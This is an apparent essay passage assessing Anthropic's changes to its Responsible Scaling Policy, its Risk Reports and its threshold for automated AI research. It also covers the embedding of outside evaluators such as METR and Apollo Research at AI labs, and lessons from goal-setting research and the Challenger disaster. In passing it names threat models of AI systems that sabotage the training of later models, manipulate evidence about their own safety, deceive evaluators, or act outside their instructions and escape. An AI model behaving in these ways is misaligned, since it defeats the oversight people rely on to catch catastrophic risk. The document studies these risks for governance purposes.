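In its original policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it still publicly promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

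Anthropic named certain dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons, and matched them to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model was about to gain one of these abilities and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to pause development. In May 2025, the company activated the third level, ASL-3, which included software that blocks dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons.

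Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. It widened over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the second version of the policy, from October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then have to press the US government to regulate. So by late 2024 the promise already depended on what competitors did, although many people still thought it was unconditional.

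### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, split the company's old commitments into two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies. The second covers measures it thinks the whole industry must take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The table follows the wording of version 3.4, in force since 8 July.

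| What AI systems can do | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend the same safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security near RAND's level SL4 |
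| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on the systems' abilities and tendencies, and on its monitoring | Make a strong argument that the systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automate AI research, or help double the pace of progress | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, and test alignment systematically | Make a strong argument that neither state-backed teams nor company insiders could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models won't cause one themselves |

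SL4, a security level defined by the research institute RAND, would protect a model's weights from theft by state-level attackers. Under its old policy, Anthropic had presented such security as something it would itself provide once its models became dangerous enough. Anthropic weakened its promises about future safeguards but, as Williams and Freund stress, didn't lower any already in place.

In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that covers its public models and any riskier ones it uses internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. It must admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models would pose much the same risk anyway. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, it must describe its competitors' safeguards and its own efforts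 to get better regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board, must then both approve the report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks the company's case about misalignment into eight claims. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. But if they do, it considers it only "somewhat likely" that other protections would prevent catastrophic harm. Readers can therefore see that the case rests mainly on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely, which is much more useful to them than a general assurance of safety.

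The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals. One was to build an internal system that finds ways around Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Williams and Freund's main complaint about the new disclosures is that the company is "grading its own homework," and in this case Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

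Outside review is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive nearly all of the private text. Since April, the Trust can also request a review in other cases, and it must approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, however, narrowed internal disclosure. Anthropic now has to show the full report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

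### When Anthropic must still delay

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists in an appendix.

In the first situation, Anthropic has a clear lead: it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then hold back until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, though it may resume if it stops believing that its lead is significant. In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument. It must then delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also promises to make a serious effort to copy any better safeguard that a rival adopts, if it can do so at similar cost, but it will not necessarily delay.

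This leaves out the situation that worries almost everyone in this debate, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. A single careless competitor is enough to remove the duty to delay. If Anthropic has four competitors, and each has an independent 70% chance of being able to make a strong argument for safety, the chance that all four can is 24%.

The new policy also changes what happens when Anthropic knows little about its rivals. As Williams and Freund explain, the company used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and must raise them only if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead, so a lack of information favors going ahead. Since the duty to delay depends on "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies, Anthropic has some reason not to look hard for it.

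In version 3.1, published in April, Anthropic clarified that it was free to pause in other circumstances, and it now says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This is a welcome statement of intent, but Anthropic can't easily break a promise merely to consider pausing.

### Anthropic's own adequacy standard

The list for the whole industry is close to an adequacy standard. Anthropic puts the burden of proof on the developer. At the highest threshold, it wants controls that even a company's chief executive can't get around, which resembles Yudkowsky's concern with trustworthy command. It also wants developers to consider that AI systems may have manipulated the evidence about their own safety, a possibility that someone with security mindset would insist on examining.

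Anthropic's list is better than Yudkowsky's in two ways. Anthropic wants third parties, ideally with government backing, to decide whether a developer's arguments are good enough, whereas Yudkowsky thought that only a few named people could judge whether a project understood alignment. Anthropic's list also doesn't require a two-year lead, so a lab can't use the list as a reason to race.

The company's own list follows the success-without-dignity standard. Anthropic argues in version 3.0 that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", and that a careful lab could make the world less safe by stopping alone. Anthropic doesn't cite Karnofsky's essay here, but he led the work on the new policy.

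For the simpler weapons risks, Anthropic's promises nearly match its recommendations, because it expects to meet them. Its promises fall furthest short of what it thinks safety requires on automated AI research, where a failure would be worst. The company says it can't guarantee the safety of such advanced systems by itself.

Anthropic had made a similar admission in January in Claude's constitution, which said that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably approach advanced AI quite differently, with more caution, less commercial pressure, and more careful attention to the moral status of AI systems. Anthropic described its work as constrained by competition, limited time and resources, and immature science, but still took full responsibility for its actions. Together, the two documents show that Anthropic largely accepts the adequacy standard as an account of what safety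 requires, but won't bind itself to meet it.

### Anthropic's reasons

The company's main reason is that if one lab paused, less careful developers could set the pace, and the paused lab could lose its ability to do safety research and influence others. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". In June it made the same point about a broader slowdown. Quartz (2026) reports its view that a credible slowdown would need several leading labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. That would be hard, since "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", and a lab that secretly kept going could take the lead.

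In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also described what it had learned from the policy's first two years. The old policy had led Anthropic's staff to build better safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. The company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it clear evidence to persuade governments and other labs, but it found a "zone of ambiguity" instead. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies ended.

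Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND's highest security level, SL5, is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, and RAND says nobody can currently reach it. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to guarantee it could meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Another argument is that the old rules discouraged honesty. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, the company had a reason not to admit it. A decision shortly before the change shows how this could happen. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling out the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required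 more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later it abolished that threshold. Nothing suggests that the judgment about Opus 4.6 was dishonest, but a company that makes close calls about its own models shouldn't also face a large penalty for concluding that one has crossed a threshold.

Karnofsky defended the change at greater length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying he was giving his own views and not Anthropic's. He acknowledged that it had been easy to think Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression. But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He said he had always thought of the policy as a first attempt, and that other big projects he had worked on had changed almost beyond recognition.

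He thought the original purpose was to build a consensus that would lead to regulation, and he had never counted on a voluntary pause. He would feel differently if there were broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power and slow it down as much as safety required. Since there wasn't, he feared that asking for too much could do harm. He wrote that "we can't leave this up to the companies."

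### Reaching the threshold

Anthropic soon had to apply the new rules. The threshold for automated AI research matters most, because crossing it makes a model "highly capable" and therefore makes the conditions for delay relevant. One way to cross it is for AI to help double the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

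In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner (2026), in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a gain of about 76 instead of 81. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they hadn't. This supports Anthropic's complaint about ambiguity, since nobody can measure acceleration precisely enough to apply a rule that requires a pause at 2.0 but not at 1.97.

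On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. This weakly supports Karnofsky's argument about honesty. A company trying to avoid the admission could have waited for clearer evidence, but a company that hides serious risks from investors can get into legal trouble, whatever its safety policy says. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The admission has much lighter consequences than it would have had under the old policy, when Anthropic would probably have needed security against state-level thieves or had to invoke its exception.

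Outsiders still can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed. The public therefore has to trust METR, which is better than having to trust Anthropic alone.

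Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic chose to slow down. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

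Neither condition for a compulsory delay seems to have applied. Amodei wrote that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic had no clear lead. After the attack on Hugging Face, nobody could have strong evidence that every competitor had its risks under control. The delay was therefore voluntary, which shows that Anthropic can slow down without having promised to. But Anthropic decided how long to wait, and outsiders don't know what findings would make it wait longer.

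### The case against the change

The most damaging criticism is about trust. One commenter on Karnofsky's post had been asking Anthropic employees whether the company had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to advance the state of AI. Many said it had not. The commenter wrote that employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP, unlike the earlier promise, did bind the company and that people should hold it to that. Another commenter thought that people had chosen careers in reliance on the promise to pause. These critics argued that if the company can rewrite a commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient, it was never a commitment.

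Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what, and couldn't remember hearing such promises himself. He and other defenders also pointed to the policy's escape clauses. The clauses are a fair answer to anyone who read the policy after October 2024, but a much weaker one to people who relied on the 2023 version, because its exception for an "extreme emergency" didn't cover ordinary competition. Williams and Freund agree with most of Anthropic's reasoning, but think the company let people believe the promise was binding and failed to correct them.

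Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, doubts Anthropic's larger strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In this strategy, Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible, and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. He considers its idea of the top "woefully inadequate", so he thinks getting others to copy it doesn't justify speeding up the race.

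Other critics argue that Anthropic treats political will as fixed when it could help to create it. Amodei had said in an interview that he did not advocate pausing the technology at all, that a pause wasn't possible, and that trillions of dollars of capital were lined up against him. A commenter replied that a company forced by its incentives to abandon important protections ought to be shouting for help and telling the public that a pause is both possible and desirable. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing much harder for rules that bind all of them.

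Karnofsky answered that the new policy was itself an attempt to help, because detailed risk reports and outside reviewers would make regulation easier. Anthropic has since given a better answer by calling for regulation and slower development. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called for mandatory testing in June. Fortune (2026) reports that in July he and more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if necessary. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." In November he proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors.

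The charge was stronger in February than it is now. It still has some force, because Amodei continues to describe stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable." He fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, and he believes that companies can build it safely. Someone who accepts those reasons can oppose a pause without the argument about incentives. But a company that wanted a pause and felt unable to stop alone would describe a pause differently in public.

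### How the decision scores

Under the adequacy standard, the decision is a step backward. A competent civilization wouldn't let a company train a model that might cause a catastrophe until the company had made a strong argument for its safety, and Anthropic itself recommends much the same. It has now declared that it meets the threshold for its most demanding recommendations. If it can't make the required argument for the models it is building and goes ahead anyway, it fails the standard, whatever its rivals do. The old policy wasn't adequate either, since after 2024 its exception would have let Anthropic continue in a close race, so the decision was a smaller step backward than the headlines suggested.

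The success-without-dignity standard requires comparing the change with what would otherwise have happened. Williams and Freund consider three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which in its view would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and disclose more. They were unhappy with the change at first but came to prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still see a drawback, since a real pause would have been a much more credible warning than a report in which a company admits high risk and then justifies going ahead. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without making similar disclosures.

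The promise's value depends largely on whether rivals would have joined a pause. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 50% without a pause. A pause that the other labs join would raise it to 55%, while a pause by Anthropic alone would lower it to 48%, because a careful lab would lose its influence. Pausing is then worthwhile if the others are more than 2/7 (about 29%) likely to join.

In February there was little reason to expect other developers to join Anthropic in a pause, but this has since become more plausible. OpenAI has paused training twice, though both times because of its own incidents. After the first, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Sam Altman as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development." But he did not promise to stop if Anthropic did, and Chinese developers might not follow even if every American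 lab agreed.

The length of the pause matters too, and Williams and Freund's three options leave out a limited one. Anthropic could have promised to stop for, say, six weeks at a serious threshold, whatever other labs did, and to continue the pause only if rivals joined. Such a pause might raise the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point if rivals joined and lower it by only a tenth of a point if they didn't, since a leading lab wouldn't lose its influence in six weeks. On those numbers, the pause would be worthwhile if the chance of rivals joining were above 9%. Anthropic's recent delay suggests that it could have kept such a promise without losing its influence.

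By this standard, the new policy is probably better than a promise Anthropic would have gotten out of once it became too burdensome. It brought more disclosure, and Anthropic later admitted to reaching an important threshold. But it is worse than what Anthropic could realistically have promised. Williams and Freund suggest modest additions, such as minimum spending on its safety goals and board approval for releasing any model above a certain capability level. Together with a short unconditional pause, these would have kept part of the old promise without asking Anthropic to give up its place at the frontier.

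## Which standard leads labs to improve

A standard can correctly describe what safety requires without changing anyone's behavior. It could influence the researchers who do the safety work, the executives who decide how much of it to fund, or the outsiders who can put pressure on those executives. These groups respond to different things, so a standard that influences one may not influence another.

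### Keeping researchers at work

Yudkowsky offered dignity, measured in log odds, partly as a remedy for despair. One reader explained that this might help because people may be better at sensing which of two plans is more dignified than at judging which is less likely to get everyone killed. If both plans seem to leave a 0% chance of survival, someone who sees three units of dignity in one and four in the other can still choose the better plan.

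Ladish agreed with the strategy but thought the name would put people off. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he noted that a web search for "dying with dignity" mostly finds pages about terminally ill patients who end their own lives. He also wrote that a leading alignment researcher had just told him they were less motivated because Yudkowsky constantly said every plan would fail. Ladish didn't know how common this was, and he worried more that people would stop trying to think of good plans.

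Other readers of Yudkowsky's post reacted in opposite ways. One called the attitude "tantamount to giving up" and expected to fight much harder for a wonderful future than for dignity. Another wrote that expecting to die soon, along with family and friends, made it seem more worthwhile to leave a well-paid job and work on preventing the catastrophe. A colleague of Yudkowsky's advised people to try several attitudes and keep the one that worked for them. That is good advice for an individual, but we can't learn from the comments which attitude works for most people, because anyone who found the post discouraging enough to leave the field probably didn't stay to comment.

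Hope can also do harm by encouraging reckless plans. Another commenter pointed out that it is much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves alignment. If a reckless plan does 20 times as much harm as a good plan does good, a hopeful slogan has to inspire more than 20 good plans for each reckless one to do more good than harm. Ladish answered that people drawn to destructive plans are usually bad at carrying them out, and mentioned the cult Aum Shinrikyo. But Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, which weakens the example.

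Each outlook also suits some people's interests. Karnofsky suspects that pessimism appeals to people who dislike public relations. One could also suspect that believing "every little bit helps" lets lab employees keep their salaries and shares with a clear conscience.

People who work at labs would seem hopeful even if none of them were fooling themselves, because optimists are more willing to work there. Suppose 100 safety researchers are evenly split between optimists and pessimists, and that 80% of the optimists but only 20% of the pessimists are willing to work at a lab. The labs then get 40 optimists and 10 pessimists, so 80% of their safety researchers are optimists. Most of the pessimists work elsewhere, and each group can mistake agreement among colleagues for evidence. Suspecting self-deception or this kind of selection doesn't show which view is true, but either is a reason not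 to settle the matter by asking what most people in an office believe.

### What experiments show about hard goals

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham's *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (2002) reviews 35 years of psychological research on whether demanding goals improve performance. The research covered more than 100 tasks and more than 40,000 participants in at least eight countries. People given specific, difficult goals consistently performed better than people told to do their best. In the meta-analyses the paper cites, the gain ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with a hard goal did better than 66% to 79% of those told to do their best.

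This seems to favor the adequacy standard, which is more specific and more difficult than "improve the odds". But Locke and Latham found that hard goals work only when people are committed to them. People are more likely to commit to a goal if it seems important and they believe they can make progress toward it. In an experiment with 140 technicians and engineers, Miriam Erez and Isaac Zidon (1984) raised the difficulty of goals step by step. Performance rose with difficulty as long as participants accepted the goals, and fell with difficulty once they rejected them.

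Preventing human extinction is clearly important, but the adequacy standard does much less to support the belief that progress is possible, especially since Yudkowsky and Soares concluded that no lab can meet it with present knowledge. Measuring progress in log odds could help by making small gains count, but a researcher never sees her score, whereas the people in most of these experiments could check how they were doing within minutes or weeks.

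Locke and Latham also describe a business game that more closely resembles a lab's situation. High school students earned money by making toys, whose prices kept changing without warning. Students with a specific, difficult goal for their total profit did worse than students told only to do their best. But students did better when they had short-term goals as well as the total-profit goal. When conditions change quickly, people need frequent feedback on whether their approach is working, and short-term goals provide it. Making toys is very different from aligning an AI system, so we can't infer from the study how large the effect would be at a lab. But the result suggests that labs should have goals for the next few months as well as a final requirement.

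Goals can also tempt people to cheat. Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma (2004) gave students word puzzles and let them report their own scores. Students with specific goals overstated their results more often than students told to do their best, particularly when they had narrowly missed the goal. A lab that grades itself against a sharp threshold faces the same temptation, which is a good reason to have someone outside the lab check its results.

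### Gloom in 63 countries

Climate change research includes a large test of gloomy messages. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 short interventions that experts had proposed. According to *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which describes the data, 83,927 people in 63 countries signed up between July 2022 and July 2023, and 59,508 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the interventions or a control group, with about 5,000 people in each.

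One of 11 interventions presented facts about the effects of climate change in a tone of doom and gloom. It increased participants' willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. The researchers also paid for a real tree each time a participant finished a dull task, which was to search a page of numbers for ones that fitted a rule. The gloomy message reduced the number of trees that participants earned, and none of the other interventions increased it.

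The result is only weak evidence about alignment researchers. They have chosen the work as a career, whereas the participants read a message for a few minutes and then did a chore. Several other interventions also reduced tree planting, so the cause may have been fatigue from a longer survey rather than gloom.

The study is more useful for thinking about the public, which is closer to the population it sampled. Sharing a message takes almost no effort, so willingness to share one doesn't show that someone would write to a legislator or turn down a job. Still, a harsh verdict on AI labs will probably spread further than a careful list of improvements, while doing little to get the tedious work done. Activists and lab engineers may therefore need to hear different things, provided both are true.

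### How a bar drifts down

People in an organization also get used to risk. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened at NASA and introduced the term "normalization of deviance". The joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals to hold back hot gas, and the designers expected that the gas would never damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that the gas had damaged the seals.

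NASA studied the damage to the seal, concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety, and accepted the risk. When later flights came back with more damage, NASA compared it with what it had already accepted. In 1985, after an especially bad case, it made the seals a formal constraint on launching, then waived that constraint for every flight that followed.

On the night before Challenger's last flight, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against launching in such cold weather. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, whereas normally they had to prove it was safe. They couldn't, and their managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

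Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, and rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. Each decision seemed reasonable in light of the previous one. But if a team accepts 20% more damage with each decision, after ten decisions it will accept about six times the original damage.

Anyone who judges a lab by recent practice risks the same drift. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, writes that news of AI agents acting outside their instructions had appeared every week or two since late August. After enough of these stories, a lab whose agents escape twice a year may look careful. The success-without-dignity standard is especially vulnerable because it compares a lab with what would otherwise happen, and assessors will be tempted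 to base that comparison on recent industry practice.

The labs' record on this is mixed so far. OpenAI paused a second time over a less serious incident than the July attack, which showed it becoming less tolerant of trouble. In his September essay, Amodei urged every frontier company to "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them" (OAI-HF is his abbreviation for the attack on Hugging Face). But OpenAI had carried on after the first warning signs in May, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause.

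A fixed requirement doesn't by itself keep standards from drifting. NASA's designers had ruled out damage to the shuttle's seals from the beginning, but the requirement failed because people who needed the shuttle to fly could grant exceptions. The case supports a fixed requirement only if someone outside the chain of command decides when to waive it.

### Why a distant ideal can be ignored

Lab executives may also ignore a standard they have no hope of meeting. Suppose six safety measures would cost a lab $0.1, $0.2, $0.4, $0.8, $1.6 and $3.2 billion, or $6.3 billion in all, and a reputation for full safety would bring in recruits and customers worth $3 billion. If the lab gets credit only for adopting all six, it will adopt none. If it gets credit worth $0.5 billion for each measure, it will adopt the three cheapest.

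That is real progress, but it may not be enough if safety is only as good as its weakest part. The lab then stops adopting measures because the fourth costs more than the credit it earns. An assessor could shift credit from the cheap measures to the expensive ones, but $3 billion in credit can't cover measures that cost $6.3 billion, however it is divided. To get the lab to adopt the rest, somebody has to make skipping them more expensive, usually through law or liability.

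In the second part of his essay, Amodei describes how a lab gets credit for responsible practices. He says that many recruits have joined Anthropic because of such a practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this account, and he doesn't say how many companies then adopted one. But executives plausibly care about losing good researchers to a rival.

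This pressure works only if recruits can tell the labs apart, which is another reason to use the lower grades on a scale. Someone who believes every lab fails can still refuse to work at any of them, and that would hurt the labs if enough people did the same.

### Did criticism open the labs to outsiders?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside assessors work inside their companies. Critics had wanted something like this for years, so it is a useful test of what leads a lab to change.

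Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, laid out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

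| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Materials | Company laptops, office space, and tools close to what Anthropic's own risk teams use | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can talk freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved, and must otherwise involve the company first |
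| What the company can remove | Information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model designs | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| What assessors can say about removals | Whether they think a removal was justified | How removals limit their conclusions |

OpenAI's other arrangements vary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to find out how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work than independent oversight.

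The best evidence about motives is what the companies said when they made their promises. In the September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down, with embedding evaluators as the first step, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. Mowshowitz dates Altman's promise of similar access to 12 September, the weekend Amodei's essay appeared, and describes the promise as a response to Anthropic. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) connects Altman's promise to both the attack and Anthropic's announcement. The attack and, in Altman's case, Anthropic's example therefore seem to have been the immediate causes.

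The trend began before the attack, however. METR had reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in October 2025. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR also reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses.

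Law played a smaller part. On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

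The accord came after both chief executives had made their promises, so it can't explain them. It may have helped hold OpenAI to a commitment, since the company presented its program as a way of meeting the accord. California's lawsuit can't have prompted the program, because the state sued on the day OpenAI announced the program, and Transluce's own announcement is dated three days earlier. The state's investigation had begun before then and could have had some influence, but nothing public shows that it did.

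Critics mainly contributed the remedy. In an online discussion well before the attack, an Anthropic employee had called third-party audits a "fabricated option" because nobody could yet carry them out. Someone at METR wrote elsewhere that the labs' unwillingness to share access was the bigger obstacle, and suggested placing a METR employee inside a lab to observe. That proposal already existed when the attack made outside checks urgent. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in September that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

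That is an adequacy argument, because Apollo started from what an assessor would need to catch such a failure and worked back to the access required. A critic who asked only whether labs were more open than the year before would have had less reason to demand anything new. But similar arguments had circulated for years without any lab letting an assessor work on site. We can't tell how much the incident, the rivalry and the political attention each contributed, because this is a single episode and all three came within three months.

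Assessors can also create pressure. NPR reports that METR's November findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation. Outsiders can't demand action on a problem they don't know about, so even a modest program may help critics who think it doesn't go far enough.

### Steps toward a fixed bar

Many researchers told NPR that OpenAI's program fell far short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

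The limits on conversations matter because employees often know where to look. Apollo can't publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least tell the public that it refused.

Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing good assessors when nobody was forcing it to, but also says plainly that the company has not kept Altman's promise. Grading this way avoids both problems described above. Giving OpenAI credit for a step it could take now gives its executives a reason to take it, and keeping the bar at employee-level access means next year's assessors can't treat the pilot as normal. The same approach should apply to Anthropic, which has come closer to that bar but may not deserve a passing grade.

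In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be one. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some lab staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside. Anthropic can also withdraw any power it has given METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiners.

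Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, which partly answer the complaint because they don't let Anthropic veto what METR publishes. METR doesn't need the power to give orders if it can warn the public. But the objection about authority still holds, because a company that disliked the warnings could end the arrangement. Money is another weakness. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) conceded that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. It also announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation.

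A fixed bar for outside assessment could require that assessors see what a company's own risk staff see, speak freely to employees, and publish without the company's consent. It could also require that the company be unable to choose, pay or remove them. By its published terms, Anthropic has largely met the requirements about access and publication, while OpenAI has met them only in part. Neither has met the requirement about choosing, paying and removing assessors, and neither can meet it alone, because it requires independent funding and probably a law. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He notes that Amodei proposed his plan while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public.

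OpenAI's program will soon provide a cleaner test of whether criticism leads labs to improve. Apollo's four months should end around March 2027. If OpenAI then gives assessors access to its internal messages and staff without another serious incident or a new law, criticism will deserve much of the credit. If it repeats the pilot on the same terms, critics will have less reason to think that public disappointment is enough to change what labs do.

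### Plans for different amounts of political will

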